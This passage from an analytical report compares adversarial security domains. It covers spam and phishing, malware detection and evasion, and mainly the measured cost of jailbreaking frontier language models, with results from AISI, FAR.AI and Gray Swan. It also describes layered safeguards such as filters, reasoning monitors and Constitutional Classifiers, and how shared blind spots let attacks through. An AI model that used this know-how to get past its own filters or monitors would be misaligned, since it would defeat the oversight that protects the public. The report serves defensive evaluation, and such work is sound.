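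Targeted phishing, in which a criminal writes to a chosen person and pretends to be someone they trust, has not reached state 3. The criminal may send only a few messages, perhaps from a colleague's hijacked account, so there is no bulk campaign to recognise and the sender may have a clean record. The message also need not advertise anything. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Heiding and colleagues found that personalised phishing messages researched and written by AI had a click rate of 54%, the same as messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages.

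The profits are also much larger. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 lists $2.77 billion in losses across 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals typically trick a company into paying them. The average loss was about $129,000 per complaint, compared with about $50 for a spammer's commission on a sale. Even if only one message in a thousand succeeded, a criminal could spend $100 on each message and still profit.

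## What did malware detectors achieve against authors who adapt?

A spam message that gets past a filter usually wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, but one malicious program that gets past an antivirus product can lock all of a company's files. Since the 1980s, antivirus makers have faced opponents who adapt, and they have known for almost as long that a perfect detector is impossible.

### Why can't a program detect every virus?

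The proof comes from Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, which correctly answers for every program whether it is a virus.
2. Someone else can then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the answer is "virus", the program infects nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects other programs.
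3. Both answers are wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Watching what programs do doesn't solve the problem of detecting viruses, because some harmless programs behave like them. Cohen's example is a compiler, a tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program. A compiler that produces a new version of itself meets the definition of a virus.

The proof rules out only a checker that is never wrong, so one that is rarely wrong may still be possible. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. He expected the balance between defenders and virus writers to keep shifting, because defenders can always find a way to detect a particular virus and virus writers can always produce one that a particular detector misses. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice,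 even if none can work in theory.

### From signatures to learned detectors

Early antivirus products checked files for signatures, patterns taken from known malware. Signatures rarely flag harmless files, but vendors can write one only after someone finds the malware. Malware authors responded by releasing many slightly different versions of each program. Vendors then added general rules about suspicious features, and monitors that watch a program as it runs. Some authors made their programs behave harmlessly while being monitored.

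Malware detectors next adopted machine learning. The security company Elastic wrote in *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* that learned models are much less brittle than signatures because they also recognise new versions of known malware. Antivirus products now combine signatures, general rules and learned models (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025, *EMBER2024*).

VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, processes around 1.8 million samples a day. Many of the malicious ones are closely related. Joyce and colleagues assembled 1.6 million malicious files from 2023 and 2024 and identified 6,787 families, or groups of related programs. Twelve families accounted for 34% of the files. A detector that recognises the common families can therefore catch a large share of new malware.

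### How quickly does a learned detector go out of date?

Malware and ordinary software both change, so the files a detector must classify gradually become less like those it was trained on. Researchers call this concept drift. Many early studies hid its effect by mixing files from different years and splitting them at random into training and test sets, which allowed a detector to be trained on later variants of the malware it was tested on.

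Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall *R* (the share of malware that the detector flags):

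F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

When the training and test sets randomly mixed apps from different dates, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. DREBIN's average recall was 0.48, so it missed about half the malware.

Regular retraining recovers much of the loss, but someone has to check which new apps are malicious. The table shows the results when the team labelled the apps the detector was least sure about each month and retrained the detector with them. The last column uses an estimate cited by Pendlebury and colleagues that an average company can label 80 apps a day.

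| Apps labelled over two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 | 90 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 900 |

Nine days of work brought more than half of DREBIN's possible gain, and the last 810 days brought almost nothing.

A longer study, *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), found that updating detectors with newly labelled apps slows the decline in their scores but doesn't stop it. The study trained detectors on apps from 2013. The best scored 0.93 on apps from 2014, but none averaged more than 0.48 on apps from 2018 to 2025. With 400 newly labelled apps a month, one method scored 0.96 on the 2014 apps but averaged 0.71 on the 2018 to 2025 apps.

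Malware authors didn't cause all of this decline. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had drifted further from their 2013 patterns than malicious ones had, probably because Android and its programming tools changed. Using drift to measure the effect of deliberate evasion therefore overstates that effect.

### A changed program must still run

An attacker can change the colour of every pixel in a photograph and still have a valid photograph. A careless change to a program can make it do something else or crash, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four constraints on the attacker:

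- The attacker must be able to make the change automatically.
- The program must keep its function.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any cleaning-up that happens before the detector sees the file.

A detector usually works from a list of a program's features, such as the permissions an app requests. An attacker can calculate which list would look harmless, but may be unable to build a working program that matches it. For instance, malware that steals text messages needs permission to read them.

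These constraints make each attack harder to design, but automation can make it quick to repeat. Pierazzi and colleagues produced thousands of altered apps that evaded both DREBIN and a version hardened against attack, in a few minutes per app on average. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) reports an automated attack that uses only a detector's verdict, "malicious" or "benign", and succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven Android detectors.

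Adversarial training helped considerably, cutting the success rate of attacks to below 17%, even when attackers had full access to the detector. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, attacks fooled the best network on about a fifth of the images it normally got right. But the protection weakened when attackers could make kinds of changes that the defender hadn't trained against. Ordinary retraining to keep up with new apps also weakened it, so the team had to develop a method that updated the detector while preserving its resistance to attacks.

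Defenders do better when attackers have less freedom. Biggio describes a filter that detects database commands attackers try to slip into websites. Training it against attacks raised its detection of disguised commands from 40% to more than 90%. Biggio thinks securing a model by itself is hard in general but may work where inputs are simple and attackers are tightly constrained.

### Contests and a commercial failure

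From 2019 to 2021, companies including Microsoft ran public contests in which entrants tried to get working malware past learned detectors. The first contest used three detectors, and the organisers concluded in Hacktivity's *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020) that a general way past all three was "not that hard" to find.

In 2020 contestants could submit detectors too. *Against All Odds* (2020), the winning team's account, reports that attacks got past the winning detector 23% of the time, and past two others 58% and 94% of the time. But one team of attackers got all 50 of its malware samples past the winning detector.

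The results for 2021 look much better. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best detectors missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 malicious submissions, and that for the first time no attacker got a perfect score. But this average doesn't show much about how well the best attackers did. The winning team evaded the six detectors a total of 196 times with only 600 queries. Its members had also built the winning detector, so they knew one of their targets unusually well.

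Commercial products have had similar problems. In July 2019 researchers at the firm Skylight Cyber announced what they called a universal bypass for CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85% on the malicious files tested. The vendor measured 50% in its own tests. Even an unskilled attacker could have used the technique. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed the word "universal" and said the technique bypassed one component in certain circumstances.

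The company released a fix three days after it learned of the problem, and customers' computers installed it automatically. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws, expected the fix to stop the published technique and make similar ones harder to find. But the centre thought the model almost certainly had other features attackers could exploit, and it didn't expect an easy solution.

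### Defences around the detector

The centre advised companies to use several layers of protection. Email servers and network monitors should check files before they reach a computer, and antivirus makers should keep their signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through only one attack in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same attacks.

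Layers of the same kind miss some of the same attacks. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 products flagged at first. At least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products recognised each of them. This somewhat overstates the risk to customers, because products may not do all the monitoring on VirusTotal that they do on a customer's computer. Still, adding a different kind of protection should help more than adding another scanner.

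One such protection is to detect intruders after they get in. Endpoint detection and response software records what programs do on each computer, so security staff can trace an attack and disconnect the affected machines. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reports that the median time before a victim discovered an intrusion fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Better monitoring is only part of the reason for the drop, since ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment.

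Another approach is to restrict which software can run. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy, but that it was unacceptable to people who want to benefit from each other's work. Modern phones are a compromise. They isolate apps from one another, and most users install apps only from an official store. Google said in 2025 that it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from internet sources than in apps from its own store. Google has an interest in promoting its store, and people who install apps from elsewhere may take more risks, but the difference is very large.

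### Why do breaches continue when detectors score so well?

Some high scores come from unrealistic tests. Pendlebury and colleagues trained the detector MaMaDroid on a set that was 90% malware. It scored 0.96 on later apps when 90% of them were malware, but only 0.30 when the share was a realistic 10%, because far more harmless apps could then set off false alarms.

Careful tests can also overstate how well a detector would protect a company's network. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on a year of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless files. If a company received a million new files, 100 of them malicious, the detector would catch about 94 of the 100 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The company couldn't investigate them all, so it would have to make the detector less sensitive and miss more malware.

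The average also hides much lower scores on the hardest files. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test files, 0.90 on malware from new families, and 0.57 on the files that every antivirus product had missed. The score drops when malware makes up a smaller share of the test files, but that can't be the main reason for the 0.57, because the share was even smaller in the test on new families. Learned detectors do fairly well on malware that is merely new, but much worse on malware that has already evaded other products.

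Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, as they do with jailbreaks. If each malicious file independently has a 94.5% chance of detection, there is a 43% chance that at least one of ten will evade detection. A careful attacker can do better by testing files against antivirus products before sending them.

Many intruders don't need malware to get in. The security company CrowdStrike reported that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2024 were free of malware, up from 40% in 2019. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen login to enter the network of Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. Even a perfect malware detector would not have flagged that login. The criminals released ransomware nine days later, and the breach exposed data on about 190 million people.

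### AI on both sides

Language models have made malware easier to write. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal who seemed unable to produce working malware without AI had used Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. That November, Google described the first malware it had seen that queried a language model while running. Some of it was still experimental, but Russian government hackers had used one of the programs against Ukraine.

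Making malware easier to produce mostly weakens defences that rely on having seen a file before. A new version of a program still has to lock files or steal passwords to be useful to a criminal, and a behaviour monitor can look for that. It also has to reach the victim's computer, and better code alone doesn't get it there.

Defenders use language models to investigate suspicious files. In August 2025 Microsoft presented Project Ire, an AI agent that takes a program apart and decides whether it is malicious. An agent like this could reduce the work of labelling files, which limits how often defenders can retrain their detectors. On a public set of Windows drivers, 98% of the files it flagged were malicious, and it found 83% of the malware. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems couldn't classify, the kind defenders most need help with, 89% of the files it flagged were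 malicious, but it found only 26% of the malware.

### Which end state did malware reach?

For ordinary malware that criminals spread widely, well-maintained devices have reached state 3, rarity through cost, as the large email providers have for bulk spam. Both defences depend on constant updates. Once vendors recognise a malicious program, they can protect all their customers within days, so its author has to keep paying for new versions.

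Against criminals who choose their victims, detectors alone are in state 4. Skilled attackers can still get past them at a modest cost, and a fix for one technique leaves others available. Layered defenses and faster response make the whole attack harder, but it remains profitable. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, initially estimated that victims paid ransomware gangs about $814 million in 2024. That was 35% less than in 2023, but about four times Rao and Reiley's estimate of the entire spam industry's annual revenue.

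Phone security has made more lasting progress, mainly because phones limit what software can do. Crowdfense, a company that buys undisclosed software flaws, advertised up to $3 million for a way into an iPhone in 2019 and $5–7 million in 2024, though actual prices may differ. Few criminals can spend that much on one technique, but a government can, and may consider the price reasonable for access to a single important target.

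## How has the cost of jailbreaking leading models changed?

The time or money that testers spend finding a jailbreak is the closest equivalent to the sums that companies publicly offer for iPhone exploits. Only a few organisations have measured this, and their methods differ. They found that the time or money needed has risen steeply for some models and some kinds of request, but testers can still jailbreak other models for less than $300.

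### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests of two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. In both tests, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one.

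Search time rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, a 42-fold increase. That is about 5.4 doublings (log₂ 42), or one every five weeks. At the same pace, a similar search would have taken more than 12,000 hours a year later, or about six years of full-time work.

But two measurements are too few to establish a trend, because finding a jailbreak involves luck. To estimate the effect of luck, we can assume that an expert's chance of success in the next minute stays the same however long they have searched. If both models were equally hard to jailbreak, the later search would still take at least 42 times as long as the earlier one in about 2% of cases (1/43), so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the 95% confidence interval for the true increase runs from 1.1-fold to about 1,600-fold, so the doubling time could be anything from two and a half weeks to nearly five years.

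The two searches also involved different work. With the earlier model, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. With the later model, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak, other attackers might be able to use it within minutes, until the developer blocked it. But the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

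Biology is also one of the most heavily defended domains. The Institute found jailbreaks much faster for other kinds of harmful requests, even on the same model, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Results also varied widely between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

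### Cybersecurity in 2026

In 2026, the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal cybersecurity jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

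The next model, GPT-5.6, went through several rounds of testing and repair. According to OpenAI's system card, a document on the model's safety, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

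A criminal would probably need more time than the Institute's testers did. The testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they could immediately see how the filters had classified each message. Real attackers have none of this information, and nobody has measured how much longer they would take without it. But at $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $1,200. Even ten times that is far below the $200,000 cost of the hypothetical biological jailbreak used earlier to illustrate state 3.

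The cyber results show that the five-week doubling time was not a general rule for leading models. If it had been, a search in mid-2026 would have taken years. But the cyber and biological domains differ too much to treat the cyber results as a simple continuation of the biological comparison.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The best one it found at first let an attacker solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, without the safeguards stopping the model. After further repairs, that fell to 0%. Human testers with inside information still found other jailbreaks within hours. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert time may become a less useful measure of cost.

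GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, appears to be harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. An attacker who picked attacks from these tests at random would need about twelve tries on average to jailbreak Astra, and two or three to jailbreak Sol.

Part of this difference may come from how OpenAI builds its tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI generated its fixed list of jailbreaks by attacking earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. OpenAI took half of the list from an attacking program it hadn't used to train Astra, to check whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over a conversation. In that test, OpenAI counts the model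 as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts. This measure is a better guide than an average refusal rate to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### What does it cost to jailbreak four leading models?

FAR.AI's ranking expresses the difficulty of jailbreaking a model in dollars. The team tested four models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It collected 67 jailbreak components, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It then tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 assembled by an experienced tester.

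The team had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If a combination worked on at least four, the team tried it on 24, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

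| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model. Someone with this much skill would hardly need to search, so the attack would mainly take their own time.

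The $58 and $278 are what the team spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of stopping at the first success. In this estimate, the attacker tries each combination on eight requests and then tests the promising ones on 103. With 103 requests, the attacker has an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick help a searcher less than ten different tricks.

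By this method, a universal jailbreak for a single domain costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where random search found none on any model. An attacker who skipped the quick test on eight requests would pay about five to eleven times as much. The models rank in the same order under every method the team tried, but the domains don't. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber was Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains with a result. The figures are therefore good for comparing models but poor for predicting what a criminal would actually pay, especially since they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

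Errors in judging the answers may have made some models look safer than they are. The team checked its automated judge against people's verdicts on 600 answers. The judge rarely called a harmless answer harmful, but it missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of the harmful biology answers at random, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would appear to work on only 67% of them, and would have about one chance in twelve of reaching the required 75%. The random search found no biological jailbreaks, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The judge can't have missed every biological jailbreak, though, because the expert-guided search found ten against the older Grok 4.3.

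The expert-guided search found no universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains it found about as many as on the older Grok 4.3, or more. The random search found more overall on Grok 4.5. A developer can therefore strengthen a model's defenses in one domain without strengthening them in others. The test showed no change between Anthropic's or OpenAI's releases, since it found no universal jailbreaks on their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either.

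### How can zero successes give a price?

A search that finds nothing can still limit how common working jailbreaks are. Suppose a share *f* of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is

(1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−1000*f*).

This chance is 5% when 1000*f* is about 3, because −ln 0.05 is 3.0. If *f* were larger than 0.3%, the search would have found at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time. More generally, after *n* trials without a success, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

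If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have to test about 333 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their cost formula and get a lower bound of about $14,200. The true cost could be much higher, or this kind of search might never succeed.

The bound applies to the average cost, so some attackers would succeed for less. If the true average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent only $1,420 would still succeed nearly 10% of the time, and a hundred such attackers working separately would probably find about ten jailbreaks. The figure also can't be used to rank the models that share it, because the team gives $14,200 for every model and domain in which it found no jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology.

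More importantly, the bound covers only attacks that stay fixed during the test. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive searches, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such searches can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to plateau.

FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute had earlier found one for cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards between the two tests, so the results may not describe exactly the same system. Even so, a model can withstand every attack on a long public list and still be jailbroken by a specialist within a working day. FAR.AI's results for the two strongest models are good evidence that casual attackers will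 fail, but they don't show that either model has reached state 2, which requires the best attackers to fail.

### Break rates in public contests

Gray Swan runs contests in which members of the public try to break models whose names it withholds. Across the 24 models in its November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The table shows how many attempts an attacker would need, calculated with the earlier formula for independent attempts.

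| Break rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (lowest) | 231 | 998 |
| 2.8% (average in Gray Swan's figures for 26 models) | 25 | 106 |
| 11.4% (highest) | 6 | 25 |

Even for the most resistant model, sending 231 messages would take a patient person an afternoon and a program a few minutes. But this calculation is unreliable because attackers differ so much. Suppose one attacker in a hundred succeeds on 30% of attempts and the others never do. The average break rate is 0.3%, but an attacker picked at random has only about a 1% chance of success after 231 attempts, instead of 50%.

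Gray Swan's figures for 26 models suggest that attackers differ in skill. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, or almost 1,300 each on average, but only 1,179 of them broke a model, averaging 133 breaks each. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who made 1,300 attempts would have succeeded. Some participants probably made only a few attempts, though, so skill need not explain the whole gap.

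Attempts by the same person aren't independent either. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak on the fiftieth attempt may succeed on most of the next fifty. A low break rate could therefore mean that everyone occasionally gets lucky, or that a few people have a method that nearly always works. The second is much worse for a developer worried about biological weapons.

Break rates also depend on what testers count as an attempt. Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over a conversation. Success against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% with conversations, and success against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% to 73%, but success against Nova Lite fell by 35 percentage points. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of conversational attacks dropped by 45 points.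 Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing that models need protection, but its results include decreases in success rates as well as increases.

Contest averages have changed little. In a spring 2025 contest, participants succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025), a break rate of 3.4%, compared with 2.8% in the more recent figures. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different (the 2025 contest targeted 44 kinds of harmful behaviour by AI agents) and participants may have become more skilled. The averages also combine well-defended and poorly defended models, so the best developers could still have made large gains, but there is no sign in these figures that models in general have become several times harder to break.

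In Gray Swan's separate tests of weapons-related requests, two models had higher break rates for biological weapons than for chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for biological weapons was 2.9%, about twice its rate for chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Sol's rates were 3.3% for biological weapons and 2.3% for chemical weapons. These figures don't contradict the UK AI Security Institute's finding that biological jailbreaks take experts longer, because a single break may be much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. Which domain is most resistant can therefore depend on how testers measure resistance.

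### Do jailbroken models lose ability?

A jailbreak would be less dangerous if it also made the model worse at the task. Nikolić and colleagues studied this "jailbreak tax" in 2025 by training models to refuse harmless questions whose answers are easy to check, such as maths problems, and then jailbreaking them. They found that some jailbreaks greatly reduced accuracy, by as much as 92%.

Even a moderate loss of accuracy would protect against projects that need many correct answers. If a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy per answer from 90% to 72%, its chance of getting ten in a row right falls from 35% to less than 4%.

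More recent work suggests that developers can't count on this protection. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as evidence that the loss disappears as models become more capable. In OpenAI's own test, which turned off the safeguards' blocking, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks with OpenAI's best universal jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that answers obtained with its universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

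These results come from strong jailbreaks, and cheap ones may do more damage to a model's performance. FAR.AI's prices don't show whether this is true, because the team checked whether answers were specific, relevant and compliant but not whether they were correct. A $58 jailbreak for Grok 4.5 could therefore produce detailed instructions that don't work. A novice might not notice the errors, and an expert who could spot them would need less help. So reliable help may cost more than the jailbreak itself, but the recent evidence gives little reason to expect a large difference for the most capable models.

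### What if the attacker uses another model?

An attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 instead, so the cost of getting harmful help depends on the model that is cheapest to jailbreak among those capable enough for the task. In FAR.AI's test, the gap between the most and least resistant models was more than 200-fold, so making the most resistant model even harder to jailbreak would not have hindered an attacker for whom Grok was capable enough.

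Open-weight models lower the cost further, since attackers can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. Even with its safeguards intact, DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 98–100% of FAR.AI's low-skill tests. FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of the model to write many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard.

Attackers who choose an open-weight model give up some ability, but less than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model may therefore keep a new and dangerous cyber skill from criminals for only about half a year.

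The Institute argues that such a delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare. A company could use the new model to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers get an equally capable model. The delay might be less useful in biology, since developing and distributing a vaccine can take much longer than patching software.

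## What produced the gains, and what do they cost?

The two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's fixed attacks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have filters and monitors around them in addition to refusal training. The filters and monitors probably explain most of the rise in the cost of jailbreaking. The computing power they need has become cheap, so their larger drawback is now that they also block harmless work.

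### One request, five checks

Suppose someone wants help growing a dangerous pathogen and wraps the request in a jailbreak. On a well-defended service, the request might face five checks:

1. An input filter, usually a smaller language model, scores the request for signs of danger.
2. The main model decides whether to answer, based on its refusal training.
3. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, a monitor checks that reasoning for signs of a harmful task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists wider monitoring of models' reasoning among its plans for stronger safeguards.
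4. An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway.
5. Account review looks for suspicious patterns over days or weeks, and may end in a ban.

The filters run separately from the model, so a jailbreak that overcomes the model's refusals doesn't switch them off, as SecurityWeek explains in its coverage of a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5.

Fable 5 passes many blocked requests to an older, less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The user still gets an answer, and an attacker who gets past the older model's refusals gets weaker help. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model.

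As with layers of malware protection, extra checks add much less if they fail on the same attacks. Suppose each of four automatic checks misses 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.16% of attacks get past all four (0.2⁴). Now suppose one attack in ten exploits a shared blind spot and gets past each check 90% of the time, while each check misses about 12% of the other attacks. Each check still misses about 20% overall, but about 6.6% of attacks now get past all four, assuming failures are independent within each of the two groups.

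| Number of checks | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.6% |

With the blind spot, adding the third and fourth checks stops fewer than three more attacks in a hundred. The 6.6% figure also underestimates the success rate of a skilled attacker, who will use only attacks that exploit the blind spot after discovering it. About 66% of that attacker's attempts will get past all four checks (0.9⁴).

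### Filters trained on artificial attacks

Anthropic's main filters are called Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" of plain-language rules that defines what they should block. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how a developer turns such rules into training data:

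1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover each category in the rules, and then both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model that has read descriptions of known techniques invents further attacks.
4. The developer adds ordinary questions and answers from contractors, so that the filter also learns what to leave alone.

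If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate a new training set without waiting for real attackers to supply examples.

The output filter also has to work quickly. If it needed the complete answer, a user would wait ten seconds for the first word of a 600-token answer from a model that writes 60 tokens a second. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it to predict, after every token, whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. The user can start reading at once, and the service cuts the answer off if the filter's score gets too high.

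Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had triggered.

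This early version refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on jailbreaks it had not trained on. The model alone refused 14% of the attempts, and adding the filters raised this to more than 95%. The filters therefore stopped at least about 94% of the attempts the model would have let through. They increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

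People attacked the strict version and software attacked the practical one, so the 2025 results don't show that one system could be both robust and convenient.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found ways to disguise a request or an answer so that it looked harmless by itself. The disguises made the model less useful, cutting Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in another. But the researchers expected attackers to find versions that reduced its performance less.

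The team replaced the separate input filter with a filter that judges each answer together with the request. It then reduced the cost in stages and had people try to get each system to answer eight weapons-related questions. A weakness counted as high-risk if it produced answers to at least six of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Worked on all eight questions | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
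|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

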